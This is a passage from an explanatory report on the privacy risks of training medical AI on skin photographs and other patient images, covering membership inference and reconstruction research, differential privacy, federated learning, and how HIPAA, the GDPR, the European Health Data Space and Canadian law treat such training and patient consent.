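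The true-positive rate is the share of people in the training set whom the attack identifies as being in it, and the false-positive rate is the share of people outside the set whom it also identifies as being in it. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 10,000 patients are in a training set. An attack with a true-positive rate of 50% and a false-positive rate of 1% identifies 50 of those 100 patients, along with 99 of the other 9,900.

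An attack's average accuracy over all patients can hide a few who are fully exposed. Suppose a developer trained a model on images from half of a group of 2,000 patients, and an attack guesses whether each patient was in that half. If the attack is always right for 20 patients and right half the time for the other 1,980, it will be right for around 1,010 of the 2,000, or 50.5%. That average looks harmless even though 20 patients have no protection.

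### What the *Nature* study found

Knolle, Menten and colleagues measured this risk for each patient in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (*Nature*, 2026). They used seven datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, eye images, skin photographs, electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and emergency department records. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so each patient's data was used to train about 100 of the models.

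The team then calculated how well an attacker could tell the two groups of models apart from their confidence in the correct answer:

AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the average and spread of confidence p, converted to log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), among models that trained on the image, and μ₀ and σ₀ are the same for models that did not. The cumulative normal distribution Φ turns the result into a probability. A score of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and 1 means the attacker can always tell whether a model trained on the image.

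If Ellen's picture raises typical confidence from 90% to 97%, and the spread is 0.5 in both groups, the score is 0.96. If it raises confidence only to 91%, the score is 0.57.

The attack, which tries to tell whose images a model was trained on, did little better than guessing on average, but a few patients in every dataset were highly vulnerable to it. The skin photographs came from Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of 16,523 images from two online dermatology atlases. The share of these photographs with near-perfect attack scores rose steeply with model size and image resolution.

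| Model trained on skin photographs | Photographs with a score of at least 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Small residual network | None |
| Larger residual network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, images of 64 × 64 pixels | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same transformer, images of 128 × 128 pixels | 1 in 10 |

The last row means that roughly 1,600 photographs were almost fully exposed. That model was also much better at diagnosis than the residual networks, so a developer would have good reason to choose it. Attacks on the much larger X-ray collection succeeded less often, which suggests that more training data lowers the risk.

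Fitzpatrick 17k has no patient codes, so the team counted each photograph as a separate patient. This may understate the risk. If a patient has two similar photographs in the collection, a model trained without one may have been trained on the other, which makes it harder to tell apart from a model trained on the first. The team saw this effect in early experiments when it split up patients' records.

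The scores are also for a well-equipped attacker with many comparison models. In a more realistic test, the team attacked two publicly available chest X-ray models using only one ready-made comparison model and no specialised hardware. The AUCs were 0.61 and 0.65. Some of that success may reflect differences between hospitals, because the images in each training set came from different hospitals than the images outside it.

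### Why rare diseases and small groups are more exposed

With thousands of examples, a model can learn what an ordinary mole looks like without relying much on any one picture. When a disease has only a handful of examples, the model has to rely heavily on each one. Knolle and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between privacy and performance, particularly for rare diseases.

The researchers looked at the 1% of records most vulnerable to attack and checked which patients they came from. Among the emergency department records in this group, Black patients appeared 31% more often than in the whole dataset, patients with cancer 18% more often, and patients on Medicaid 126% more often. Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Mammograms with findings suspicious of cancer appeared almost 13 times as often as expected, although the developers had trained the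 models only to estimate breast density.

Small groups were generally the most exposed, although group size correlated only weakly to moderately with risk. Dermatology developers have few photographs of dark skin and rare conditions and are trying to collect more, so the first patients to contribute may take on the most risk.

### What an attacker learns

Someone who already has Ellen's clinical photograph can see her mole, so the attack tells them only that she was in the training set. This reveals very little if the company trained on patients from many ordinary clinics. But if it trained only on people with melanoma, or only on patients of an HIV clinic, her presence in the set reveals a diagnosis that the photograph may not show. A patient could also use the attack to check whether a company had trained on her photograph without permission.

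The attacker may not need the exact record. Knolle and colleagues found that some patients remained exposed when the attacker had only one of the 12 signals in an electrocardiogram, or only basic details such as age, symptoms and vital signs.

Training on a patient's record can also change a model's predictions for that patient's later records. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, compared models that had trained on a patient's earlier records with models that had not. With one type of model, predictions differed significantly for 2.25% of patients' later emergency records and 93.53% of the records used in training. Some electrocardiogram predictions still differed more than 25 years later. Nobody seems to have tested whether a new photograph of someone's skin would reveal that an old one was in the training set.

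The same study found that when patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their healthy records were more likely to miss it. A skin clinic would want to avoid using the model on such patients, but de-identification makes them hard to identify.

### Getting the image back

An attacker who already has an image can use membership inference to test whether the model was trained on it, or can use reconstruction to try to recover training images they don't have, at least approximately.

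Training images are easiest to recover from image generators. In *Unconditional Latent Diffusion Models Memorize Patient Imaging Data* (2024), Dar, Seyfarth and colleagues trained diffusion models on CT, MRI and X-ray images, then generated as many images as there were in each training set. On average, the models had memorised 37.2% of the training data, and 68.7% of the generated images were copies of a patient's scan. The training sets were small, ranging from 242 to 10,000 images. On X-rays, the software used to detect copies caught about 83% of those a person had labelled and wrongly flagged about 6% of the new images.

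Larger training sets make copying less likely. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, planted an artificial mark in one training image and looked for it in the output. The mark reappeared with its original image 47 times when the training set had 875 chest X-rays, and once when it had 3,500. The generators either left the mark out or reproduced the whole training image, and never learned to add the mark to an image of a new patient.

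The same might be true of a tattoo. Someone who knows that a patient has an unusual tattoo could generate thousands of pictures, search them for the tattoo, and then see the patient's rash around it. Dombrowski and Kainz also found that rare prompts make copying more likely, so asking for a very unusual diagnosis could make the model reproduce an image of the one patient who had it. According to *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (Scardace, Guarnera and colleagues, 2026), duplicate images and long training also increase the risk.

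No one has measured how often skin-image generators copy their training data. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* comes closest. Its generator learned from 8,012 real images, and a strict similarity test matched only seven of its 275,472 synthetic images to one of them. But the same test matched only 9.9% of pairs of real photographs that showed the same lesion, so it could have missed many copies.

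Reconstructing training images is harder with diagnostic models because they normally output only a few percentages. The attacker usually needs the model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. In an undergraduate project, *Re-identification Risk of Medical Imaging-Based Deep Learning Models*, Lee (2025) tuned an X-ray generator until its images produced the activity expected from a classifier's weights. The attack worked best on a transformer that had overfitted, or fitted its training examples too closely. The generator could already produce realistic chest X-rays, so a convincing image from it is not necessarily a real patient's.

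| Attack | What the attacker needs | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The photograph or a close substitute, the model's confidence scores, and usually a comparison model | Whether the patient was in the training set |
| Copying from a generator | Access to the generator, and a way to recognise a copy, such as a known tattoo | A picture close to the original |
| Reconstruction from a classifier | The model's weights, and often a generator for similar images | An approximate picture, which may not show a real patient |
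| Reconstruction during shared training | The updates that a hospital sends while training | Sometimes an almost exact picture |

None of these attacks supplies a name by itself.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result of a calculation. Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Privacy for Deep Learning in Medicine*, give the standard definition:

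Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

M is the randomized training process, D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one record, and O is any set of possible results. Adding or removing Ellen's photograph can therefore multiply the chance of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Developers often set δ to about one divided by the number of records.

A smaller epsilon means stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Ellen's photograph was in the training set. If δ is zero, access to the finished model can raise that estimate to at most 73% when epsilon is 1, and 95% when it is 3. When epsilon is 10, the limit is above 99.99%, so the formula guarantees almost nothing. Real attacks usually fall well short of the limit.

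Developers usually achieve this by changing how the model is trained. The software calculates how each photograph would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that is too large, so that no single photograph has much influence. It then averages the changes from a batch of photographs, adds random noise to hide the influence that remains, and updates the model.

Differential privacy normally limits the privacy loss, measured by epsilon, for one record. If a patient contributed five photographs, an epsilon of 1 for each could mean an epsilon of 5 for the patient. Knolle and colleagues found that differential privacy made their attacks less successful, but that some patients with several records were still more exposed than the limit for one record would allow. They recommend calculating the limit for each patient.

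### The cost in accuracy

How much performance a model loses in private training depends heavily on what it was trained on beforehand. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues tested this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026). When epsilon was at most 1, models first trained on other chest X-rays lost little, with their average AUC falling from 0.871 to 0.821. For models first trained on labelled everyday photographs, it fell from about 0.846 to 0.668.

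The smallest dataset had 12,000 training images, similar in size to many skin collections. On this dataset, the AUC of the model that started from everyday photographs fell from 0.885 to 0.594, not far above guessing. Starting from other patients' X-rays avoids most of this loss but leaves those patients' privacy unprotected. When the team also made the first stage of training private, the average AUC was 0.772.

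*End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports accuracy less than 5% below that of an ordinary model, with an epsilon of 1, on DermaMNIST, a set of very small skin-lesion images. But about two-thirds of those images show ordinary moles, so a model that labeled every image a mole would be right about two-thirds of the time. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a model detects rare cancers.

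Huang and Xie (2025), in *Steps Adaptive Decay DPSGD*, explain that private training handles rare diagnoses worse because a photograph of an unfamiliar disease calls for a large adjustment to the model, and the software shrinks large adjustments. Their method uses looser limits early in training. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images, it raised accuracy by 2.15% over an earlier private method, with an epsilon of 3. They set δ at 1 in 1,000, about ten times looser than is conventional for a dataset of that size.

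The patients who most need privacy protection are therefore the ones a protected model is most likely to misdiagnose. Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, and only a few checked how privacy affected different groups of patients. A dermatology developer should report results for each diagnosis and skin tone alongside epsilon. Knolle notes in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted differential privacy.

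### What federated learning hides

In federated learning, hospitals train a shared model without pooling their images. Each hospital downloads the current model, trains it on its own photographs, and sends back the changes to the weights. A central server combines these changes into a new version, and the process repeats.

This keeps the photographs away from the developer and the other hospitals, so a break-in at the central server would not expose them. But the changes each hospital sends are derived from its photographs and can reveal them. As Lee notes, researchers have reconstructed images almost pixel for pixel from such changes. Hospitals can add noise to their changes before sending them, or encrypt them so that the server can read only the combined total.

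Knolle and colleagues point out that federated learning also gives no protection against their attacks. The finished model has still learned from everyone's photographs, so a consortium of skin clinics would need differential privacy or strict access controls as well.

### When a model is anonymous under the GDPR

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, the EDPB decided that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. The model is anonymous only if, for each person in the training set, the likelihood that someone could extract their personal data from it or obtain that data by querying it is insignificant. As with photographs, regulators consider the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

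This makes the *Nature* results legally important. A developer can't rely on an attack's average success rate if one patient in ten is almost fully exposed. The EDPB expects developers to test their models against attacks including membership inference and reconstruction, and to document the results. A developer could argue that hardly anyone has both a patient's clinical photograph and a reason to run the attack. That argument is fairly strong for a diagnostic model on a hospital's own system, and much weaker for an image generator that anyone can download.

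In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority took a more permissive view of language models, arguing that they do not store personal data because they contain only statistical relationships between fragments of words. This argument is hard to apply to an image generator that reproduces a patient's scan.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully, for example without a valid legal basis:

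- If the model still contains personal data and the same developer uses it, the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too. Regulators decide case by case.
- If a different company, such as a hospital, uses that model, it should first make appropriate checks on whether the developer trained it lawfully.
- If the model is truly anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not make its use unlawful. The GDPR still applies to any new patient photographs that someone puts into it.

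Regulators can still punish the unlawful training by fining the developer, ordering it to delete the training data or, if proportionate, ordering it to delete the model. The opinion does not analyse the additional rules for health data, so it only partly answers the question for skin images.

### HIPAA and Canadian law

HIPAA's Privacy Rule has no test for whether it covers a trained model. A model that a hospital trains only on photographs that already meet the de-identification standard should fall outside HIPAA too, but it is less clear whether HIPAA covers a model trained on identifiable photographs. In its explanation of a security rule proposed in January 2025, HHS said that HIPAA protects patient information in prediction models that a covered entity maintains, but it did not explain how to tell whether a model contains such information.

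A hospital that wants to give a company a model trained on patient images is safest treating the model like a dataset and asking an expert to assess the risk of re-identification. HIPAA's Safe Harbor method is a poor fit because nobody can search millions of weights for a face or a medical record number.

Canada's privacy regulators published joint principles for generative AI in December 2023. They treat inferring information about an identifiable person as collecting personal information, which needs legal authority. They also expect developers to guard against attacks that reconstruct training data. The principles contain no test for when a model itself is personal information, so under PIPEDA the natural starting point would be the "serious possibility" test from *Gordon*.

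In December 2021, Canadian regulators in British Columbia, Alberta and Quebec also ordered Clearview AI, a US face-search company, to delete the images of people in their provinces that it had collected without consent, and the numerical face templates it had made from those images. A template describes one person's face, so the orders do not settle what should happen to a diagnostic model trained on images of thousands of people.

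### US orders to delete models

The FTC has made companies destroy models built with improperly obtained data. Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, used customers' photographs to develop face recognition and kept pictures after people deactivated their accounts. Under a 2021 settlement with the FTC, it had to delete the retained pictures and any face-recognition models built with users' photographs.

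In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data its app had collected from children without their parents' permission. In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar requirement over its use of face recognition on shoppers.

These orders did not require anyone to show that a photograph could be recovered from the model. If a skin-checking app promised to use pictures only to assess the user's mole and then trained a product on them, the FTC could seek deletion of the product even if no known attack could recover a picture from it. In Europe, showing that the model was anonymous would at least help the developer keep using it.

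Courts have rarely had to consider how far the FTC's power to require model deletion extends, because the companies agreed to it in settlements. The FTC also generally has no authority over non-profit hospitals. Deleting a model can be disproportionate if only a few hundred of its million training photographs were improperly obtained. A developer that records which photographs went into each version of its model can at least retrain without the improperly obtained ones, or show that an older version never used them.

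## What permits training on images that are still identifiable?

A developer can lawfully train on identifiable skin photographs in all three jurisdictions if patients consent or if the project fits one of several narrower permissions, most of them for research. HIPAA lets a review board waive the patient's permission. The GDPR requires two legal grounds, and Canadian law requires consent, with exceptions. A hospital studying its own archive usually has more options than a company seeking to build a product.

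### HIPAA's permissions

The Boston hospital can ask each patient to sign an authorisation. The form must describe the photographs, name who will share and receive them, state the purpose and include an expiry date or event, though a research form can state that it never expires. It must also state that patients can revoke it and that HIPAA may no longer protect the photographs once the developer has them. If the developer pays for the photographs, the form must disclose that. The hospital generally cannot make treatment depend on a signature.

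An authorisation can cover any purpose and any picture, including a full face. But authorisations are slow to collect for an old archive, and the patients who sign may differ from those who don't. Suppose 10% of patients have dark skin. If 30% of them sign, compared with 60% of the other patients, they will make up only about 5% of those who sign.

For research, an institutional review board or a privacy board can waive the authorisation. The board must find that the project poses no more than minimal risk to privacy, based on plans to protect the identifiers and destroy them as early as possible, and on written assurances against reuse. It must also find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver or without the identifiable information. A hospital with 10,000 patients from the past 15 years has a fair case for needing the waiver, since many will have moved or died.

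HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge". A study of whether a model misses more melanomas on dark skin easily meets this definition. A company that wants photographs only to improve a product, and plans to publish nothing, has a much weaker claim to be doing research.

The third option under HIPAA is the limited data set, which needs neither the patient's signature nor a waiver. The hospital removes 16 kinds of identifier but can keep full dates, towns and five-digit ZIP codes. Ellen Marsh's record could still list her birth date, Boston, 02115 and 14 March 2026. The hospital can share the data set only for research, public health or health care operations, HIPAA's term for running the organisation. The recipient must sign a data use agreement that limits who can use the data and for what, requires safeguards, and bans identifying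 or contacting patients.

A limited data set must exclude full-face photographs and comparable images, as under Safe Harbor, so it does not help a developer that needs whole-face images of rosacea. However, the list of identifiers to remove leaves out Safe Harbor's catch-all for other unique characteristics. A photograph of a custom tattoo could arguably stay in, protected only by the data use agreement, though a careful hospital would still crop the tattoo out.

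Without authorisations, the hospital generally cannot sell the photographs for profit under either research option, but it can charge a reasonable fee for preparing and sending them.

### A contractor's own product

Suppose a company stores and sorts the hospital's photographs as a business associate and now wants to train its own mole checker on them. Under HIPAA, the contract can authorise only uses that the hospital could make itself, with narrow exceptions for the company's own management and for combining several clients' data to support those clients' operations. A new commercial product is hard to fit into the management exception, although the company might argue that improving its software is part of managing its business.

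If the contract allows it, the company can de-identify the photographs to HIPAA's standard and then train on them. Without that permission, the company may not de-identify them for its own purposes. A hospital should therefore look for a de-identification clause before signing an ordinary storage contract.

The hospital has more freedom when it trains a model for its own use. HIPAA counts quality improvement as part of health care operations, as long as producing generalisable knowledge is not the main aim. So a hospital that trains a model to sort its own dermatology referrals may need neither authorisations nor a waiver.

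### Two grounds under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, the developer needs a lawful basis from Article 6 and an exception from Article 9, which otherwise prohibits processing health data. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), the Court of Justice confirmed that processing health data under an Article 9 exception also requires an Article 6 basis.

Explicit consent can satisfy both articles. It works best for a company that collects photographs through its own app, provided that the company asks separately from the terms of service and still assesses the moles of users who refuse. It is harder for the hospital in Lyon, because a patient waiting for a biopsy may think that refusing will affect her care. The hospital could reduce this pressure by waiting until after treatment and having someone other than her doctor ask. Under Recital 33, people can also consent to an area of research when not every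 project is known yet.

A public hospital can often rely on a task in the public interest under Article 6, if EU or national law gives it that task. Research is part of the legal mission of many university hospitals. A company rarely has such a task, so it usually relies on "legitimate interests". It must then show that it needs the photographs and that patients' interests do not outweigh its own. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

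Neither basis lifts the Article 9 prohibition. The most promising exception is scientific research, which under the GDPR includes technological development and privately funded work. A hospital could combine this exception with public interest, and a company with legitimate interests. Research also counts as compatible with the hospital's original purpose in taking the photographs, as long as safeguards are in place, such as pseudonymising the data where possible.

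The GDPR's research exception needs a basis in EU or national law, and national laws differ. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets clinics reuse their own patients' data for research without consent, but mostly prohibits them from passing identifiable data to third parties under that rule. French law generally requires the CNIL's authorisation unless a project follows one of its standard methodologies. A company also has to show that its work is research, and labelling a product roadmap "research" would not show this. A written protocol, an ethics review and a plan to publish would support the claim.

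### Royal Free and DeepMind

From 2015, the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, gave the AI company DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, an app that warns doctors of acute kidney injury. The trust wrongly relied on patients' implied consent to "direct care", the ground that lets a doctor send a blood sample to a laboratory without asking for a signature.

In July 2017, the ICO found that the trust had broken the UK data protection law then in force. Patients would not have expected the hospital to use their records to test an app, and the trust had not told them enough about it. Fiona Caldicott, the official adviser on the use of patient data in England, had already concluded that the transfer was for testing, not direct care. Most of the 1.6 million patients did not need treatment for kidney injury at the time, which supports her view.

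The ICO required the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess the privacy risks and commission an audit, but imposed no fine. A later claim for damages on behalf of the patients failed in the Court of Appeal in December 2024, partly because the patients' circumstances differed too much for a single claim.

Streams did not use machine learning, but a skin clinic could make the same mistake. Sending a developer one patient's photograph for a diagnosis is care, but the clinic needs a legal ground that covers development if it sends the whole archive so that the developer can build the tool.

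### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that entered into force in March 2025, will create a common procedure for reusing health records. Most of its rules on reuse apply from 26 March 2029, including those for data in electronic health records. Those for some other categories, such as genomic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031.

Suppose the company in Lyon wants 50,000 skin photographs from hospitals across France. It would apply to a national health data access body for a permit. A company can qualify on the same terms as a university because the regulation permits training and testing algorithms, including AI in medical devices, as part of health research that aims to benefit patients or other users. The regulation bans uses such as marketing or setting someone's insurance premium.

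The company would have to explain why anonymised data were not enough. If it succeeded, it could use pseudonymised photographs inside a secure processing environment, a controlled computer system from which users cannot take individual records. The regulation provides the exception to Article 9, but the company would still need an Article 6 basis, such as legitimate interests. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once.

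Users can take only non-personal data out of the environment. They could therefore probably take out a diagnostic model that resists membership inference, but not an image generator that reproduces patients' photographs. The developer should test for both problems before the project ends, because a model that fails may have to stay on the access body's servers, where it is of little use.

Patients can opt out of reuse at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. An opt-out applies only to permits issued after it, so a project that already has a permit can keep using the photographs. Countries can make limited exceptions to the opt-out for some public-interest work, mainly by public bodies.

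This system should produce more representative datasets than asking every patient for signed consent, because patients who don't respond stay in. That also means less protection for people who never learn that they can refuse. The smallest practices are exempt from supplying data unless a country decides otherwise, so a dataset could lean towards hospital patients with more serious disease.

### AI training in the Digital Omnibus

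The proposed Digital Omnibus would make it easier to find an Article 6 basis for training AI but would do little for clinical photographs. Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission's new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI systems. Many developers already do so, although Cornelißen notes that the legality of this practice has been disputed.

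The member states initially opposed Article 88c in their April 2026 draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. But the position the Council agreed in October includes a similar rule, Article 88bis. It would let developers rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI without asking for consent, and people would have a right to object.

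Health data would get a separate and much narrower exception. It would cover only health data included incidentally in training material collected for another reason. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. The Council of the European Union described the exception as meant for controllers that do not initially intend to process sensitive data.

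A dermatology company collects health data deliberately, so the exception would not cover its training set. It would still need explicit consent, a research law or another Article 9 exception. The exception would mainly help a company that trains a general image generator on billions of web pictures and incidentally collects some images of rashes.

Another part of the Commission's proposal, a definition of scientific research, might have helped dermatology developers more. The GDPR mentions scientific research in several articles but doesn't define it, as the Jacques Delors Centre points out. A clear statement that commercial research can qualify would make the research exception safer for companies to use. The Council's first draft removed the definition, which EDRi welcomed.

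Several governments have criticised Article 88bis. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), Spain wants to keep requiring companies to justify their use of real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia object to special rules for one technology. In *AI* (2026), noyb calls the text a "digital expropriation" and argues that the Council's safeguards add nothing, because the right to object and the duty to take protective measures already exist.

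The privacy group is right about the safeguards. Its claim that companies' interests would automatically prevail is less certain, because the text refers to the existing legitimate-interests basis, and Cornelißen reads the text as keeping the balancing test. Article 9 would limit developers' use of clinical photographs on either reading.

Parliament has not yet agreed on a position. Lawmakers presented its first draft report on 13 July 2026 (Tar, 2026, *EU lawmakers' first draft sets stage for changes to Digital Omnibus package*). MLex's *Stronger privacy safeguards proposed for EU Digital Omnibus* reports that the draft would strengthen privacy protections and roll back some measures meant to ease compliance. The two lawmakers in charge disagree. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants "a real deregulation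 agenda" and thinks Europe cannot have leading technology companies without freer use of data.

Kaljurand has also questioned a proposal to let AI developers process sensitive data to detect and correct bias. She argued at a parliamentary hearing, covered in IAPP's *European Parliament LIBE hearing tackles Digital Omnibus skepticism*, that the proposal implies AI needs fewer safeguards than other processing. Dermatology is a good argument for the proposal, because a developer cannot tell whether its model fails on dark skin without data on patients' skin.

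### Consent and research in Canada

Under PIPEDA, the dermatologist in Winnipeg normally needs the patient's consent before giving an identifiable photograph to a developer. Consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect the patient to understand what will happen to the photograph, why, and with what consequences. Because health information is sensitive, the consent should generally be express. A clinic also cannot refuse to treat a rash unless the patient agrees to AI training, since the treatment does not depend on it.

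PIPEDA has an exception for "statistical, or scholarly study or research, purposes". It applies if the research cannot achieve its purpose without the information, obtaining consent is impracticable, and the organisation tells the Privacy Commissioner beforehand. The organisation does not need the Commissioner's approval. If it uses the information itself, it must also keep it confidential.

The word "scholarly" makes the exception hard for companies to use. A clinic that works with a university on a published study of melanoma detection could probably rely on it, but a company that trains a product and keeps the results secret probably could not. The cost of contacting thousands of patients does not by itself make the work scholarly.

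Ontario's health privacy law, PHIPA, has a more formal procedure. A researcher who wants photographs from a Toronto hospital submits a written application, a research plan and a research ethics board's approval. The board considers whether the research needs identifiable information, whether the safeguards are adequate, whether asking for consent would be impractical, and how the public interest in the research compares with the public interest in privacy.

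The hospital can still refuse after the board approves the research plan. If the hospital accepts, the researcher signs an agreement to follow its conditions. The researcher may use the photographs only for the approved plan, and may not contact patients unless the hospital first gets their consent. A hospital that uses its own photographs for research also needs a research plan and board approval.

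PHIPA defines research by its aim of producing general knowledge, much as HIPAA does, and does not limit it to universities. A company could therefore apply for approval of a study, but that approval would not let it use the same photographs for its next product.

### What Bill C-36 would allow

Bill C-36, still before Parliament, would add a legitimate-interest exception to the consent requirement. According to Gowling WLG, an organisation could collect, use or disclose personal information for an activity in which its legitimate interest outweighs any reasonably foreseeable adverse effect on the individual. A reasonable person would also have to expect the activity, and its purpose could not be to influence the individual's behaviour or decisions. The organisation would first have to carry out and document a privacy impact assessment, which the regulator could ask to see.

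This exception could matter more for skin photographs than the EU's Article 88bis. Canada has no equivalent of Article 9, so the exception would cover health information, though the sensitivity of that information would weigh against the organisation. The failed Bill C-27 limited its version to collection and use, but Bill C-36 would also cover disclosure, so the Winnipeg clinic could in principle give photographs to a developer without consent.

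A reasonable patient probably would not expect her images to be used to train AI. A patient who shows a doctor a rash expects the doctor, and perhaps a specialist, to see the picture. A clear notice might change what she expects, but if notices were always enough, a clinic could avoid the need for consent just by putting up a poster. A developer should not build a dataset on this exception until the regulator or a court explains how far it goes.

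The bill's allowance for internal research looks more dependable. Blakes explains that an organisation could use de-identified information for internal research, analysis and development without consent, subject to conditions. A company that runs a skin-checking app could therefore remove the names from its users' pictures and use them to develop a better model. It would also have to remove recognisable faces and probably distinctive tattoos.

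A company with no photographs of its own gains little, because a transfer from a clinic to another business is not internal. It also could not present the purchase of a dataset as a merger, because the bill's exception for information shared during business deals does not apply when the main purpose is to buy, sell or lease the personal information itself.

### Clinical photographs in a web-scraped dataset

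Some developers have trained on medical photographs without any of these permissions. In September 2022, an artist who uses the name Lapine searched for her own face in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to captioned web images. Companies had used the dataset to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. She found two photographs that her doctor had taken in 2013 while treating her for a rare genetic condition that affects the skin. Edwards (2022) reported the discovery in *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* and found thousands of similar patient photographs in the dataset.

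Lapine had signed a form that allowed her doctor to keep the pictures in her file. The doctor died in 2018, and Lapine suspects the pictures leaked from the practice afterwards. LAION distributed only links to the pictures, so a volunteer there advised contacting the website that hosted them. Even if that website took them down, companies that had already downloaded the pictures would still have copies.

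HIPAA would apply to the practice if it was a covered entity and failed to protect the photographs. It would not apply to LAION or to a company that trained on them. An American patient in this position would have to rely on other laws, and would struggle to prove who had posted the pictures.

LAION is a German non-profit, so the GDPR applies to it directly. Article 9 has an exception for data that the patient has "manifestly made public", but Lapine did not publish these photographs. A photo that someone posts of her own rash on an open forum might fall under the exception, though a company using it would still need an Article 6 basis. LAION could try to rely on scientific research, but a company that used the links to build a commercial product would need its own grounds. If the Council's text became law, a company that picked up such pictures by accident could use the new exception, as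 long as it deleted them once it found them.

Canada's federal exception for publicly available information covers only listed sources, such as telephone directories, court records, and publications to which the person supplied the information. Information does not qualify just because it is on an open website. The Privacy Commissioner and three provincial regulators applied this rule in 2021 when they found that Clearview AI needed consent to collect faces from social media. In 2025, an Alberta judge held that the province's version of the exception was so narrow that it violated freedom of expression, so the rule may loosen there. Training on leaked clinical photographs would still be hard to defend, because Canadian law also requires a purpose that a reasonable person would consider appropriate.

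### What patients accept

Lawful uses of patient images can still surprise patients. Salvador, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Consent and Identifiability for Patient Images*, surveyed US adults about the use of photographs of their skin in medical research, education and AI development. Asking about each use separately makes sense because a patient might be happy for medical students to see photographs of her eczema but not want a company to train AI on them. A consent form should also let her agree to some uses and refuse others.

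In an earlier German survey of 298 people, about half of whom had had melanoma, 88% were willing to provide their health data anonymously to develop medical AI (Jutzi, Krieghoff-Henning and colleagues, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence in Skin Cancer Diagnostics*). But people with melanoma have an unusually strong interest in better diagnosis, and the question assumed anonymity, which a hospital often cannot promise for a photograph. The survey therefore does not show how many patients would agree to share a recognisable face.

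### Withdrawing consent

If a patient withdraws before training starts, the developer can delete her photographs, but only if someone can tell which ones are hers. A hospital that deletes patient codes to make its dataset safer also makes her photographs harder to identify. It could instead keep the codes and the key itself, and give the developer a different random number for each photograph. When a patient withdraws, the hospital would send the developer the numbers of the photographs to delete.

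Deleting a photograph after training does not remove what the model learned from it. The surest remedy is to retrain without it, which is expensive if patients withdraw every week. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed splitting the training data into separate parts, training a model on each, and combining the models' answers. If a developer splits 10,000 photographs into 20 parts, a withdrawal requires retraining only one model, on about 500 photographs. But a disease with 40 examples would then have about two in each part, which is too few to learn from. Other methods adjust the finished model to reduce a photograph's influence, but proving that they worked is difficult.

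None of the three laws gives every patient a right to have a model retrained:

- **HIPAA:** A patient can revoke an authorisation in writing, and the hospital must stop sharing her photographs under it. This does not undo what the hospital has already done in reliance on it. Researchers can keep using photographs they already have if the study's integrity depends on them.
- **GDPR:** Withdrawal must be as easy as giving consent, but does not make earlier training unlawful. The patient can ask for her photograph to be erased if no other ground applies, with an exception for research that erasure would seriously impair. Whether the developer can keep using the finished model may depend on whether the model is anonymous.
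- **Canada:** PIPEDA allows withdrawal with reasonable notice, subject to legal and contractual limits. Under Bill C-36, a patient who withdrew consent could also ask the company to dispose of her information, according to Blakes, with exceptions such as a legal duty to keep it. De-identified information would be exempt from such requests, so removing her name could let a company keep the photograph.

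A consent form should explain that withdrawal stops future use and give the date after which the developer cannot remove a photograph from a finished model. Developers can make withdrawal more useful by training new versions on a schedule and leaving out the photographs of everyone who has withdrawn since the last one.

### Permissions by law

The table lists the main permissions for training on photographs that still count as identifiable under the relevant law. The last column covers a company that wants to train its own commercial product.

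| Law | Permission | Main conditions | Open to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Authorisation | Signed form; patient can revoke it | Yes |
| HIPAA | Research waiver | Board finds minimal privacy risk and that the research is impracticable without it | Only if the work is research |
| HIPAA | Limited data set | No full faces; data use agreement | Only for research, public health or health care operations |
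| GDPR | Explicit consent | Freely given, specific and as easy to withdraw as to give | Yes |
| GDPR | Scientific research, with an Article 6 basis | EU or national law; safeguards | Sometimes, depending on the country |
| European Health Data Space | Data permit, mostly from March 2029 | Secure processing environment; patients can opt out | Yes, for health research that aims to benefit users |
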